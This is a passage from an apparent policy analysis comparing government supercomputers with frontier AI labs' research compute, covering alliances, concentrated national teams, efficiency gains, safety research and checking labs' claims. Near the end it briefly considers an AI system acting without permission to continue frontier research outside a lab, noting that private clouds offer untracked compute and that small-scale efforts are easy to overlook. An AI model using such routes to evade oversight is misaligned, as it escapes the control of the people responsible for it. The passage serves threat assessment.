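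Existing state machines would contribute little to either project, and even pooled they fail all three tests. Those now running in the United States, Germany, South Korea, Britain and Japan add up to about 144,000 H100e. Adding Saudi Arabia and the Emirates brings the total to about 202,000, which is 7% of OpenAI's research allocation and 40% of SpaceXAI's.

Planned machines would help more. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) describes the EU's 19 AI Factories as having up to 25,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) each, or 475,000 in total. Few will reach 25,000, since Jupiter, the EU's largest machine, has only 24,000. The full 475,000 plus the public share of the gigafactories, all the American machines, the Korean government's chips, FugakuNEXT and Britain's 2030 target comes to about 1.3 million H100e. If everything were ready by the end of 2027, which it won't be, that would equal 9% to 18%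 of OpenAI's research allocation.

Most of a lab's research compute goes to experiments, which can run on separate machines. Distance is therefore less of a problem for them than for training one model across Bristol, Jülich and Illinois, which would be very inefficient. Deciding whose experiments come first is harder, because each machine already has users and several governments bought theirs to avoid depending on others.

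An alliance could also pool money to buy new compute. At roughly $19,000 per H100e, the price implied by Stargate UAE, 3 million H100e would cost about $57 billion. That is well above the €30 billion planned for all the gigafactories, but a group of rich countries could afford it. They would have to spend a similar amount again every year or two to keep up. CNAS finds that the Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of disclosed sovereign AI investment, so most potential members have yet to spend on this scale even at home.

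The United States would have a veto in practice, because Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index and Washington can withhold the export licences. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a consortium with a monopoly on frontier research. If governments closed down such research everywhere else, the consortium would have no lab to match and would need far fewer chips. Whether states could agree on such a ban and enforce it is a much bigger question than how to share supercomputers.

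### One team with everything

A government could also give all its machines to one team instead of dividing them among hundreds of projects, which would set the last term in the formula to 1. In Britain, one team's share would rise from 160 H100e to 5,448, which is still 0.2% of OpenAI's research allocation. A team with the whole of El Capitan would have 1.5%. India and Switzerland have already concentrated chips in this way on a smaller scale, for Sarvam and Apertus.

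The best argument for concentration is compute per person. Forty researchers with El Capitan to themselves would have 1,100 H100e each. A lab with 3 million H100e and about 2,700 researchers would have the same average. A small state team could therefore run its own experiments about as freely as researchers inside a lab, but it would run far fewer in total and could not follow up a promising result at the scale of a frontier run. It would also need permission to displace nuclear weapons work on El Capitan, which no president is likely to give outside an emergency.

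### Better methods

The history of AI gives some support to the idea that a smaller holder can keep up by being clever. A South Korean group led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, on between 1,024 and 1,536 H200 chips in about 73 days. The model uses only 33 billion of its parameters for each token. By the usual formula, training on 10 trillion tokens took:

**6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion = about 2 × 10²⁴ operations**

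That is 5% of the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer parameters. The state backed the project, but the company bought the chips itself. Chinese developers provide stronger evidence. DeepSeek has had much less compute than OpenAI, but Epoch AI describes its openly available models as not too far behind the best in quality.

A better method helps anyone who uses it, and a lab with 70 times as many chips can use it on all of them. Suppose new methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold every year. A team with El Capitan's 44,000 H100e could then do in just under four years what OpenAI's 3 million can do today. It would still be years behind OpenAI unless it could start from someone else's model. Many governments do this. CNAS counts 25 state-backed models whose makers name the open model they started from, and Meta's Llama is the base for 14 of them.

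Finding new methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test ideas at several scales before trusting them. A small team might still make a discovery that the labs have missed and keep it secret. That would be the surest way for a state to catch up without the chips, but also the hardest to plan for. It is less likely because the labs have more research compute and can try many more ideas, but it cannot be ruled out by counting chips.

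### What the gap means outside the labs

Safety researchers can do substantial work with public compute, because studying a finished model takes far less compute than training one. Stored at 8 bits per parameter, A.X K1 takes up about 519 gigabytes, so it fits on a single server with eight H200s, which has 1,120 gigabytes of memory. Even Britain's smallest award, 10,000 GPU-hours, would run eight chips for 52 days. Researchers who can get the model could therefore test it for dangerous abilities, study its inner workings and try to get around its safeguards.

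State-backed programmes can't test for themselves whether a training method that makes small models safer still works at the frontier. Even an experiment at 1% of the scale of a frontier run would need about 5,500 H100e for the length of the run, which is all of Isambard-AI. This work has to happen inside the labs or on compute they provide. A donation of 1% of OpenAI's research allocation would provide 30,000 H100e, more than all of Jupiter.

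Governments that want to check a lab's claims by repeating a training run also lack the compute to do it quickly. If a frontier run takes three months on 550,000 H100e, repeating it on El Capitan would take about three years. Checking a sample is more practical. A lab could save copies of the model during training, and an inspector could pick a few short stretches at random, rerun them and compare the results. The inspector would need the lab's code, data and saved copies more than a huge computer, so the power to demand them matters more than the size of the national machine. An inspector could check some other claims, such as how much compute a lab has, without using any chips.

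Claims about the research itself are harder for a government to check. If a lab reports that thousands of experiments support releasing a model, a government can rerun a few of them but can't repeat the whole programme. The lab's choice of which results to report may need checking most.

Anyone trying to continue frontier research outside a lab would face the same limits, including departing researchers or an AI system acting without permission. State-backed machines are an unpromising route because awards are small and involve named applicants, reviewers and quotas. Private clouds have far more compute. At the end of 2025, more than 7 million H100e were running outside the frontier labs with no public account of who used them.

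Cost and visibility would then limit how much compute a state could rent. At prices between $1.20 and $4.50 per H100e-hour, one frontier run would cost between $1.4 billion and $5.4 billion. It would also take more than half the capacity of OpenAI's Abilene site, the second largest in the world by compute, and any cloud company would notice a customer of that size. Renting as much compute as OpenAI allocates to research would cost at least $32 billion a year.

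Smaller efforts are much easier to fund and to overlook. A thousand H100e cost $11 million to $39 million a year, which a rich backer or a profitable business could afford. That much compute is enough to run copies of an existing model, adapt it to new tasks and test ideas on small models. A human group or an AI system could keep working for years at this scale, which is about one three-thousandth that of OpenAI's research.
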